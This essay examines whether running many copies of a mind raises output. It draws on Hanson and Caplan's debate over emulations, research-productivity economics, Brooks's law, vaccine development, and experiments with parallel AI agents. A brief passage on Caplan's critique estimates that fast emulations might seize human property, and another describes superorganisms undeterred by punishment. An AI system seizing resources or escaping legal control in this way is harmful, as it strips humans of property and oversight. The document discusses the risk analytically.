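The argument that superorganisms would succeed assumes that copying has already pushed wages down to the cost of hardware. A superorganism that gets twice as much work out of the same computer can then pay more rent than an ordinary emulation can. Sotala and Valpola think such selection could be extremely strong. If the best worker in a trade let anyone copy him, every employer might choose him even if he were only 0.1% better than the second best.

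Governments could forbid superorganisms, but Shulman expects that countries which allowed them would grow faster and gain military power. He imagines a country that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but for a superorganism the losses would be no worse than the routine deletion of its members, and it would soon replace them using new hardware. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the threat of personal punishment would not deter such members, so the law might have to act against the group's goals or its creators.

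This all assumes that emulations are cheap enough to compete with each other for ordinary work, which is far from true at the memo's prices. A superorganism that constantly reloads one saved mind would also have little variety or long-term experience. This hardly matters for short, standardised tasks, where Shulman's argument is strongest. But a client who wants an adviser with twenty years' knowledge of the business would pay more for an emulation that had lived through those years.

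### Criticism of *The Age of Em*

Hanson's book describes a society of emulations, or "ems". Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, published ten criticisms of it on Econlib. Hanson responded to each in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, and said that six were mainly about his language. Some of the other four matter a good deal to the case for copies.

Caplan's most far-reaching objection is about who gets copied. Hanson predicts ems' behavior from how humans usually behave, but he also says that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan expects employers to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and concludes that most of the book's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen. This is a strong criticism of the book's account of em life, but it weakens the claim about throughput much less, since such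 workers would put in long hours and might accept deletion more readily. They might also be even more alike, and less likely to tell an employer that a plan is wrong.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about how owners would motivate their workers. Hanson expects most ems to be poor but free of hunger and pain, with good entertainment and a comfortable retirement. He argues that pain can't be a useful motivator in advanced industrial jobs, because employers today hardly ever use it. Caplan replies that today's workers can quit, and that fear of execution powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not. In Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, Caplan quotes Hanson as saying that he took Caplan's two economic objections, including this one, most seriously.

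The argument led Hanson to write a summary of the history of slavery. Hansen (2016) objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of its statements were wrong. Historical analogies are some of the only evidence available for a scenario like this, so errors in the history carry over to the predictions.

Caplan is most dismissive of the claim that an em economy would double in size every month. Hanson's first argument for the claim is about how fast machines can make more machines. A 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days, so it could reproduce in about a week if the other half were as quick to make, and in five weeks if they took ten times as long. His second argument is that each economic era has grown much faster than the one before, and a similar jump would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. Caplan answers that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow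 growth, from zoning rules to natural resources, and that slow biological humans would have to do any essential task that ems were bad at. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the economy's annual growth rate. His doubts about a monthly doubling are well founded, because a few weak links can severely limit total output. But a group of copies could far outproduce human lawyers or programmers even if the economy grew much more slowly than Hanson expects.

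Caplan also worries about the original humans. Fast ems would live through thousands of years during one human year. He calculates that if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within one human year would be about 40%. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" for humans and could say little about what would happen after the year or two his book covers.

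The two also argued about how to score the book. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson quotes Caplan's estimate that at least 90% of the details are wrong if employers copy the most robot-like people and treat them as slaves. Hanson thought docility made little difference to most of the book, and he challenged Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan did so in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, drawing only from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. The random draw kept either of them from picking easy examples, but they could still only argue about each page.

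### If the copies are persons

In a scenario that counts only output, consent, rest and deletion are settings that an owner can adjust. If copies are persons, some of those settings are wrong to use, and nobody should create the workforce described by the highest estimates of e.

Bostrom and Shulman believe that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious, and that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, so mistreatment would count again for every copy. They tentatively propose, among other principles, that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not work without it. They don't think consent is always enough, because someone might have engineered it, or one unusually compliant person might copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass, such as Caplan's robot-like workers.

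Shulman and Bostrom (2020) worry in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that economic pressure would lead owners to delete "obsolete" minds very often and reuse their hardware. Vast numbers of adult minds that could have lived for a long time might then exist only briefly. If dying young is a great loss, these minds would have an especially strong claim to more running time. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. If it is the same person, deleting a copy might take away much less.

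Others doubt that emulations could be harmed, because they might not be conscious. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that a perfect imitation of human behaviour need not be conscious unless functionalism is true, the view that consciousness depends on how a system works. Consciousness might instead require a particular physical material. If emulations are not conscious, Kent says, they presumably have no ethical weight. Bostrom and Shulman explicitly reject views of this kind, including those of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, but no experiment has settled the matter.

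Some practical limits would remain even if Kent's doubt were correct. Hanson notes that an emulation has to act as if it feels, because it acts like the original brain. A copy of someone who would refuse to die for a contract would also refuse, whether or not it felt any fear. One of Caplan's readers suggested removing self-awareness from emulations and keeping the intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a brain part whose removal would do this and leave the rest working.

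The claim about throughput would still hold if owners respected the copies' wishes. A hundred willing copies that worked 40 hours in each week they lived through, slept normally and never faced deletion would do the work of 500 people at k = 5 if e = 1. Constantly reloading a rested state would multiply that by about four at most, apart from any improvement in the quality of each hour. Temporary copies would pose a greater difficulty. An owner who started a hundred new ones every day and could not delete them would be responsible for 36,500 after a year, each with a claim to storage or running time. The owner would do better to keep the same hundred copies working for years and accept that they would gradually become different people.

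## What human research and large projects show about adding workers

Hiring more workers is the nearest human equivalent to adding copies of a simulated mind. Research effort in the United States has grown more than 20-fold since the 1930s, and single projects have sometimes added staff within weeks. Records of this growth are hard to interpret because the problems and the tools changed while the number of workers grew.

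### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured how much progress each researcher produces in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided a technology's yearly percentage growth by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. They usually estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree. A company that spends $10 million when such men earn $100,000 therefore counts as having 100 researchers. Less talented researchers count for less, since they earn less.

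The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell 18-fold. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is counted. It is 8-fold by the most conservative measure and almost 350-fold for Intel alone, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

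For the whole US economy, progress means growth in total factor productivity, or how much the country produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two.

Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields, for medicine and for more than 85% of the companies they examined. The years of life saved per clinical trial on cancer, however, rose until the mid-1980s before falling steeply.

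These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. Going from 2,000 transistors on a chip to 4,000 counts as the same amount of progress as going from one billion to two billion. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

### Harder problems or overlapping work

Output per researcher would fall even if researchers never overlapped, as long as each discovery left a harder one to make next. The 18-fold fall therefore doesn't prove that extra researchers mostly get in each other's way. The table shows three ways to split the fall in the chip figures between these two causes, using the parallel penalty λ.

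| λ | Fall due to overlapping work | Fall due to harder problems | Immediate gain from 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 18-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 0 | 18-fold | None | None |

All three rows fit the chip record equally well, but they imply very different effects from running copies. If harder problems explain everything, a thousand copies would at first make progress a thousand times as fast, and would slow down only because they had used up the easier discoveries sooner. Adding copies would not speed up progress at all, even at first, if overlap explains everything.

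Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 for their main results and say that there is no consensus on the right value. When they repeat the calculation with λ = 0.75, research productivity falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3% for the whole economy, and by 5.1% instead of 6.8% for chips. Their conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find holds with either value, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

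Bloom and colleagues mention other possible causes. Established companies may spend more of their research budgets on defending their market position, and countries may have neglected basic research. Bloom and colleagues also cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors are now older when they first patent something and that research teams have grown. He argues that researchers must now learn more before they can contribute. Copying would largely remove this last problem, since one emulation could learn for all its copies.

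### Estimates of the parallel penalty

Fitting the research equation to historical data usually fails to separate overlap from difficulty, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho explain in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Between 1948 and 2014, US research effort grew by about 5.15% a year and total factor productivity by about 1.41%. Let β be the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find (1 − φ in the research equation). If both growth rates were perfectly steady, λ = 1 with β = 3.65 would fit exactly as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1.83, so the data would determine only the ratio of the two exponents.

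Real growth rates vary, which makes it possible to estimate λ, but only imprecisely. Research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974 in the US data, so 66 yearly observations provide about as much information on λ as three independent ones. Erdil and colleagues get a best estimate of 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8. At the usual level of statistical confidence, they can't rule out λ = 0, which would mean that the measured research effort had no effect on growth.

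Erdil and colleagues get a better estimate from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years by proposing changes and testing them in games. Its progress and the effort behind it didn't rise in lockstep, and the estimate is 0.39 with a standard error of 0.08. However, they measure effort by the number of tests completed per day, so the figure describes the effect of running more tests, which isn't quite the same as adding programmers. Volunteers may also run more tests when they already have promising ideas. For four other kinds of software, the middle estimates are between 1.26 and 2.14, with ranges so wide that they exclude very little. The range for one kind of logic software is 0.39 to 11.3.

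Other economists have compared countries, industries or companies, often counting patents as the output. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published results and found an average estimate of only about 0.2, with some evidence that journals had favoured certain results. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labor, possibly because when spending rises quickly, some of the money goes into higher wages instead of more research.

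| Basis for the value | λ | Gain from 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average of published studies, Sequeira and Neves | 0.2 | 4-fold |
| Tests of the Stockfish chess program, Erdil and colleagues | 0.39 | 15-fold |
| Assumption in the alternative calculation by Bloom and colleagues | 0.75 | 178-fold |
| US economy, Erdil and colleagues | 1.33 | 9,800-fold |

Forecasters who need a value for the parallel penalty have to assume one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75 and lowers its estimate of β from 3.1 to 2.4, because attributing more of the historical slowdown to overlapping work leaves less to attribute to ideas getting harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also include a parallel penalty in their models of AI research, but its use in several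 models isn't evidence of its size.

Even a precise historical estimate of λ might be wrong for copies, because human research has grown slowly. At the average rate since the 1930s, about 4.3% a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes roughly 160 years. As research grew, people opened new fields, built laboratories and founded journals, which gave newcomers useful work. An owner with enough hardware could start a thousand copies in an afternoon. Bloom and colleagues expect a sudden doubling of research to cause more overlap than a gradual one, so λ for a sudden wave of copies could well be lower than any long-run average.

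### Simultaneous discoveries and races

Historians have more direct evidence that scientists duplicate each other's work. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases that he and Elinor Barber had examined. Of these, 179 involved two independent discoverers and 51 involved three. Merton suspected that many apparently unique discoveries were hidden duplicates, because scientists often abandon a project when they learn that someone else has finished it.

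Merton's list shows that duplication is common but not how common, because he collected only duplicates. As a rough guide, if 1,000 researchers each choose at random among 1,000 equally attractive problems, they cover about 632 of them, and 37% of the researchers duplicate someone else's work. With only 100 such problems, 90% of the researchers do. Duplication therefore depends on the number of good problems as well as the number of researchers.

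The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied duplication in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which normally keeps them confidential until publication. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that were independently finishing the same protein. In *Scooped!*, they report that the losing teams received about a fifth fewer citations but were only slightly less likely to publish. In most of these cases, then, nearly all the work was done twice. Some of this duplication was useful, because a second result can confirm or correct the first.

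Races can also lower the quality of the work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein use a protein's known features to estimate how important its structure was likely to be. The most promising proteins attracted the most competition, and teams finished them faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on being first, so much of the damage seems to come from competing for credit. A group of copies with one owner might avoid that competition, though groups with rival owners could still race each other.

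Protein structures are unusually well-defined targets, and researchers in the field know which ones are valuable. Duplication is probably rarer where researchers have to find their own questions, although it is harder to measure there.

### Large and small teams

Adding researchers to a field is different from putting more of them on the same paper. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, studied the second case, using more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether a work opened a new direction or developed an existing one, and answered this by looking at what later authors cited. Let a be the number of later works that cite the new work but none of its references, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only the references. The disruption index is

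(a − b) / (a + b + c).

If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references, and 20 cite only the references, the index is 0.4. The index approaches 1 if a paper makes the work it cites unnecessary, and −1 if everyone who cites the paper also cites that work.

Small teams scored higher on average, while large teams more often developed recent, popular ideas. Differences in topic explained only a small part of this gap, and most of it appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams.

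Later researchers have disputed the measure. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that papers now have longer reference lists. The longer a paper's list, the more likely a later author is to cite something on it, which lowers the paper's score even if it is just as original. In their own analysis, team size has very little effect, and above about eight authors, larger teams score slightly higher.

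Even if the original result holds, an owner could learn little from it about how many copies to run. A thousand copies could work as a thousand independent researchers, as 200 teams of five, or as one enormous team. If small teams do produce more new directions, that is a reason to divide the copies into small groups, which copying makes easy, but it isn't evidence that additional copies would be useless.

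### Adding people to a late project

The best-known warning against adding workers concerns a single project with a deadline. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, stated Brooks's law in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an outrageous simplification, but he gave specific reasons for it.

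One reason is communication. If every worker on a project of n people has to coordinate with every other, there are

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs who need to talk. Three people make 3 pairs, 50 make 1,225, and 1,000 make 499,500. If each pair in the largest group talked for only ten minutes a week, everyone would spend more than 166 hours a week in conversation.

Large organisations use a hierarchy instead of having everyone talk to everyone. If the 1,000 workers form teams of ten, the team leaders form groups of ten, and the leaders of those groups do the same, only 4,995 pairs need to talk regularly, or 1% of all possible pairs. This makes big projects possible, but some information gets lost as it passes through several people. A hierarchy works best if managers can divide the project so that most teams rarely need each other, and when the problems are completely separate, hardly anyone has to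 talk at all.

Brooks's other reason is training. In one of his examples, three programmers have four months to finish a job that should take twelve person-months, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. If only that part was underestimated, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends a month training them, and only the other two make progress on the job. At the start of the last month, five people have seven person-months of work left. They also have to divide the job again, which wastes some of the work already done, so the project is late anyway.

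Brooks's law, which says that adding people to a late software project makes it later, doesn't always hold. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick later simulated software projects and found that adding people to a late one always raised its cost but did not always delay it further. New workers are more likely to help if they arrive early and the remaining work can be split into separate tasks.

### Developing several vaccines at once

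The American Covid-19 vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, is a good example of parallel work that saved time. Vaccines had usually taken years to develop, often more than a decade. The government launched the programme in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two of its vaccines that December and a third in February 2021.

Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, two leaders of Operation Warp Speed, described its strategy in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020). The programme backed several candidates that used different technologies, so that if one technology failed, the others could still succeed. It had chosen six by the autumn. Suppose each had a 40% chance of working. A single candidate would fail 60% of the time, but six independent candidates would all fail less than 5% of the time. The real candidates were not fully independent, because all six trained the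 immune system to attack the same viral protein. If that protein had been the wrong target, having six candidates would not have helped.

Manufacturing also began before the trials ended. A company normally waits for trial results before it pays for large-scale production, because it would lose money if it made millions of doses of a vaccine that failed. But it doesn't need the results to make the vaccine, so the government could remove the reason to wait by accepting the loss if a candidate failed. Other steps couldn't overlap, since nobody could test a vaccine, for example, before someone had designed it.

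Some of the waiting was unavoidable. A vaccine trial has to run until enough participants have caught the disease for researchers to compare it with a placebo. Enrolling tens of thousands of volunteers shortened this wait, because infections accumulate faster in a larger group. But adding volunteers could not shorten the three or four weeks between the two doses of the first vaccines, or the two months of safety data that regulators wanted from at least half of the participants.

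The programme also relied on earlier work, and it could be short only because many of the steps that had to be done in order were already complete. Researchers had spent decades on messenger RNA, the technology behind the first two vaccines, and had studied related viruses before 2020.

### What carries over to copies

None of these workers were copies, so applying the findings to emulations requires inference. The safest inference is that most hiring and training would be unnecessary. In Brooks's example, the manager could add two copies of a programmer already on the project. Five trained workers would then have two months to do nine person-months of work, which leaves one person-month for dividing the job again, so they might finish on time.

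Copies might also coordinate more easily than strangers, at least until they had learned different things. That would shorten each conversation but not reduce the number of pairs who need to talk. No study of human teams shows how large the advantage would be.

Part of the historical parallel penalty may not apply to copies either. A growing field often has to hire less talented people, and in a study that only counts researchers, the resulting drop in output per person can't be told apart from overlap. An owner could copy the best researcher a thousand times, which pushes λ up. But the copies would arrive suddenly and lack diversity, which pushes λ down, and the published estimates are too weak to show which effect is larger.

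The copies would still duplicate effort unless someone organised their work. A single owner could give each copy a different problem and remove the competition for credit that Hill and Stein observed. This would help only while there were enough good problems to assign.

Copying would help least when steps depend on each other or researchers must wait for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that extra researchers would eventually have almost nothing useful to do until sequential experiments finished, though some fields could still make theoretical progress or reuse old data. Computer research might be less constrained. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 1 between scientists and computing power in two image-recognition tasks, so enough extra thinking could make up for scarce computing. But that estimate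 comes from ordinary variation between human research projects, and is weak evidence about what would happen with a thousand times as many researchers.

Vaccine trials are at the other extreme. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within a few days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the vaccine about eleven months later. A thousand copies of the designers could have shortened the design stage by at most those few days. They might have planned the trials better or solved production problems sooner, but the volunteers would still have had to wait for their second dose.

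## Controlled tests of many copies of one AI model

AI models are the only digital minds that people now copy and put to work. A company trains a model once and then runs thousands of instances from the same saved state. Researchers can therefore change the number of workers while keeping their skill exactly the same, which nobody can do with human staff.

An AI model is a rough stand-in for an emulated person. Its connection strengths stay fixed while it works, so an instance remembers a job only while the text of that job is in its input. Two instances with the same task differ mainly because the program chooses each piece of text partly at random, not because they have learned different things. Findings that follow from arithmetic or from the structure of a task should carry over to emulations fairly well, but findings about the mistakes language models make may not.

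### One fast instance or many slower ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chips must also read from memory the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) calculates how these steps limit speed.

A GPU can read a model's parameters once and use them for many instances at the same time. By Erdil's figures, an H100 can do the arithmetic for about 300 short requests in the time it takes to read the parameters once. Up to that point, extra instances need almost no additional GPU time and don't slow each other down.

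The advantage shrinks with long texts, because each instance also has to read its own record of the text so far. Mistral Large 2 takes up 244 gigabytes, and one instance's record of a 100,000-token text takes up 36 gigabytes. Seven such instances together spend more time reading their records than reading the model they share. Emulations would be an extreme case, since copies would share almost none of their memory.

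To speed up one instance, an owner can spread the parameters over more GPUs so that each has less to read. But the GPUs then have to combine their results several times in each of the model's layers, which takes longer when there are more of them. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers, Erdil's simplest formula gives the time per token on n GPUs as roughly

0.64 × (√n − 1) + 42 / n milliseconds.

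Eight GPUs produce about 155 tokens per second and 26 produce 234, but 100 produce only about 160. A better network layout would make the decline less steep. Still, the formula implies a physical speed limit, because adding more of the same GPUs beyond 26 makes the instance slower. The fastest provider using these chips reached about 150 tokens per second in 2024.

The table uses Erdil's more detailed model, which includes further delays. It compares running a single instance as fast as possible with running as many instances as the same GPUs could serve at the speed he expects providers to choose.

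| Model | GPUs | One instance at top speed (tokens per second) | Instances at the usual speed | Usual speed of each (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 189 | about 470 | 107 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 122 | about 350 | 61 |
| GPT-4, from outsiders' descriptions | 460 | 106 | about 980 | 61 |

In the second row, each of the 350 instances runs at half the top speed, but together they produce about 170 times as much text. This comparison overstates how much total output is lost by running at top speed, because the GPUs could serve at least a few instances at close to that speed.

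These speeds assume speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in parallel. Erdil finds that this can double a large model's speed at about the same cost per token. Parallel hardware can therefore speed up some serial work if the guesses take little compute and are often right.

AI companies now sell extra speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster, with no change in its abilities. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*, this cost up to six times the standard price per token for Opus 4.6. A customer could therefore run up to six tasks at normal speed for the price of one fast task. Anthropic later charged a third as much for fast mode on Opus 4.8, which is still twice the standard price of Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also offers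 speeds up to 2.5 times higher. These prices fit the idea of an economic ceiling, though they reflect what customers will pay as well as what the hardware costs.

### Many copies on one problem

The simplest way to use identical copies is to give them all the same problem and keep any correct answer. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

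**1 − (1 − p)^N**.

If each copy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 copies have a 63% chance that at least one will solve it, and 1,000 copies are almost certain to succeed. These figures assume that the copies' chances are independent and that someone can recognise a correct answer.

The first assumption fails when the copies share a blind spot. A model that solves 1% of a large set of problems on its first attempt might have a small chance of solving each one, or a good chance of solving a few and no chance of solving the rest. The table shows how much this difference matters.

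| Chance of success per attempt | Solved by 1 copy each | By 100 copies each | By 1,000 copies each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every problem | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 2% on half the problems, 0% on the others | 1% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% on one problem in a hundred, 0% on the others | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let a model try repeatedly to fix problems in real software. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of success on every problem, 27 attempts per problem would have been enough to solve 99% of them, but 44% remained unsolved after 250.

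Each doubling of attempts often raises the share of problems solved by a similar amount, about five percentage points in this case. Solving 3.5 times as many problems with 250 times as many attempts gives a parallel penalty of λ ≈ 0.23. That figure partly reflects the limited number of problems, since even a perfect score would have given only 0.33.

Brown and colleagues point out that repeated attempts directly improve results where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and formal proofs. No such automatic check exists for a contract. Even a fairly good test can mislead when correct answers are rare. Suppose that one answer in a hundred is right, and the test passes every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. A hundred attempts then produce about six answers that pass, only one of which is right. Choosing the most common answer doesn't help either when the correct answer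 appears only once and a wrong answer appears more often.

Shared mistakes are a problem for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares different models on multiple-choice questions and measures how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has four options, two models that choose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study finds that models' errors are correlated, substantially more so for accurate models and for models from the same developer.

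Similar training isn't the only cause of this agreement. Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and any capable model or person might pick those. Copies of one model share all their training, so they probably agree on wrong answers even more often than different models do, although the study didn't test this. The finding about accuracy also suggests that as models improve, their remaining mistakes become more alike, which would make second opinions less useful.

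### Copies that divide one task

Copies can also split a task between them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single AI agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work alone and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a coordinating agent divides up the task and checks the results.
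- In a decentralized team, the agents discuss the task with each other over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also some direct discussion between members.

A 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of models, teams and types of task. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same total text budget, so each member of a larger team had a smaller share of that budget. The table shows the success rate of a single agent and the highest and lowest reported changes for teams relative to that rate.

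| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Best reported team | Worst reported team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

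The financial tasks divide naturally into separate parts. One agent can study news about a merger while a second reads the company's filings and a third looks at the merger's effect on the company's operations. A single agent with the same budget went through these sources one by one and didn't study any of them in enough depth.

Crafting is mostly serial. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and messages used up much of the budget. Amdahl's law predicts that helpers add little to such a task, but here they also lowered performance by taking budget from the agent doing the work.

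These results don't mean that adding a second copy with its own full budget would make things worse. The average trial had only about 4,800 tokens, a few pages of text, so even a short discussion used up much of the budget. The same discussion would take up very little of the time of a team of emulations working on a problem for a month. The contrast between separable and serial tasks should also apply to emulations, but the percentages probably won't.

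The best-supported finding is that teams help less when a single agent already does well, with a threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. With only 20 tasks per combination, the software and command-line tests have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so small differences in their results mean little. Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17-fold, but that figure is an estimate of the extra work that poor coordination causes. Teams' final failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

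Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, rises roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a team multiplies the turns by about 3.3. The factor would be 2 if agents never had to coordinate, and close to 4 if every pair had to talk, as in Brooks's calculation for human teams. In a smaller experiment with up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven, while the gains for a stronger one peaked with fewer agents.

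*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of about eight agents were the most efficient at developing web applications. In larger teams, each agent used more text on average. However, total text also rose with team size, so teams smaller than eight used less text overall to build an application.

Mixing different models didn't reliably help. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web searches. The centralized teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model, while the decentralized teams scored 2 points higher. Many of these mixtures replaced a strong worker with a weaker one, so they are a poor test of Trammell's suggestion that Einstein and Bohr together might do better than many Einsteins.

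### Copies on separate open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test on 68 separate unsolved problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and importance. Five AI models each attempted every problem once, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per attempt. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments.

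GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours. The other four models solved none. With enough hardware, 68 copies could have made all the attempts at once and finished within three days, but 66 of Astra's attempts would still have failed. For the other models, adding problems of this difficulty would have occupied more copies without necessarily producing any solutions, because throughput depends on how many of the available problems a copy can solve.

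Human mathematicians had solved none of the 68 problems, so a low success rate doesn't make the copies less useful than people. The test may also understate what the models can do, because a proof can be much longer in Lean than in ordinary writing. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to another of Erdős's problems. The written proof was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

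Even these problems are not completely separate. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a single insight could conceivably solve all seven, though this would surprise them. Copies working alone would each have to discover that insight.

They also report further attempts by Astra, with larger budgets and various setups. The table combines these with the original run.

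| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | None | None |

If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would probably have covered about a dozen problems instead of five. So the chance of success varies greatly from problem to problem, as it did in the software test.

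Running several copies at once could have saved time on problem 74, even though only one of the six solutions was needed. The six attempts took almost 11 hours on average, but the fastest took five, so an owner who started all six together could have stopped after five hours. The copies started out identical, but after a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, as do the four solutions to problem 126. The two solutions to problem 1 are essentially the same.

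The 172 failures are harder to interpret. If Astra had a 1% chance on each attempt, it would fail 172 times in a row about 18% of the time. A hundred attempts at each of the 56 problems would then solve about 63% of them, at a cost of roughly $1.7 million if each attempt cost $300. If its chance was zero, the same attempts would solve none. The test can't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't show whether running more copies would help.

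So far, extra attempts have brought diminishing returns. The original run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. The three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each, although some of that money was spent solving the same problems again. Each agent could also delegate work to further agents, but in an earlier test on other unsolved problems, agents with this option did no better than a simple agent.

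By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, 12 more than Epoch AI had solved in its own attempts. Many of the solutions came from a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month. The list doesn't show whether the additional solutions came from a better model or from more attempts. If they came from a better model, the owner of a group of emulations could not have matched them by making more copies. The copies would have needed to become better mathematicians, or the owner would have needed to scan a better mathematician.

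## Records of large groups of AI agents at work

Outside controlled tests, companies have put dozens of AI agents, and in one case about 10,000, on projects they wanted finished. The records of these projects show how copies handle real work at a large scale, but they are much less useful for judging what each extra copy added, because nobody repeated a whole project with fewer agents. People are also more likely to write up a success than a failure.

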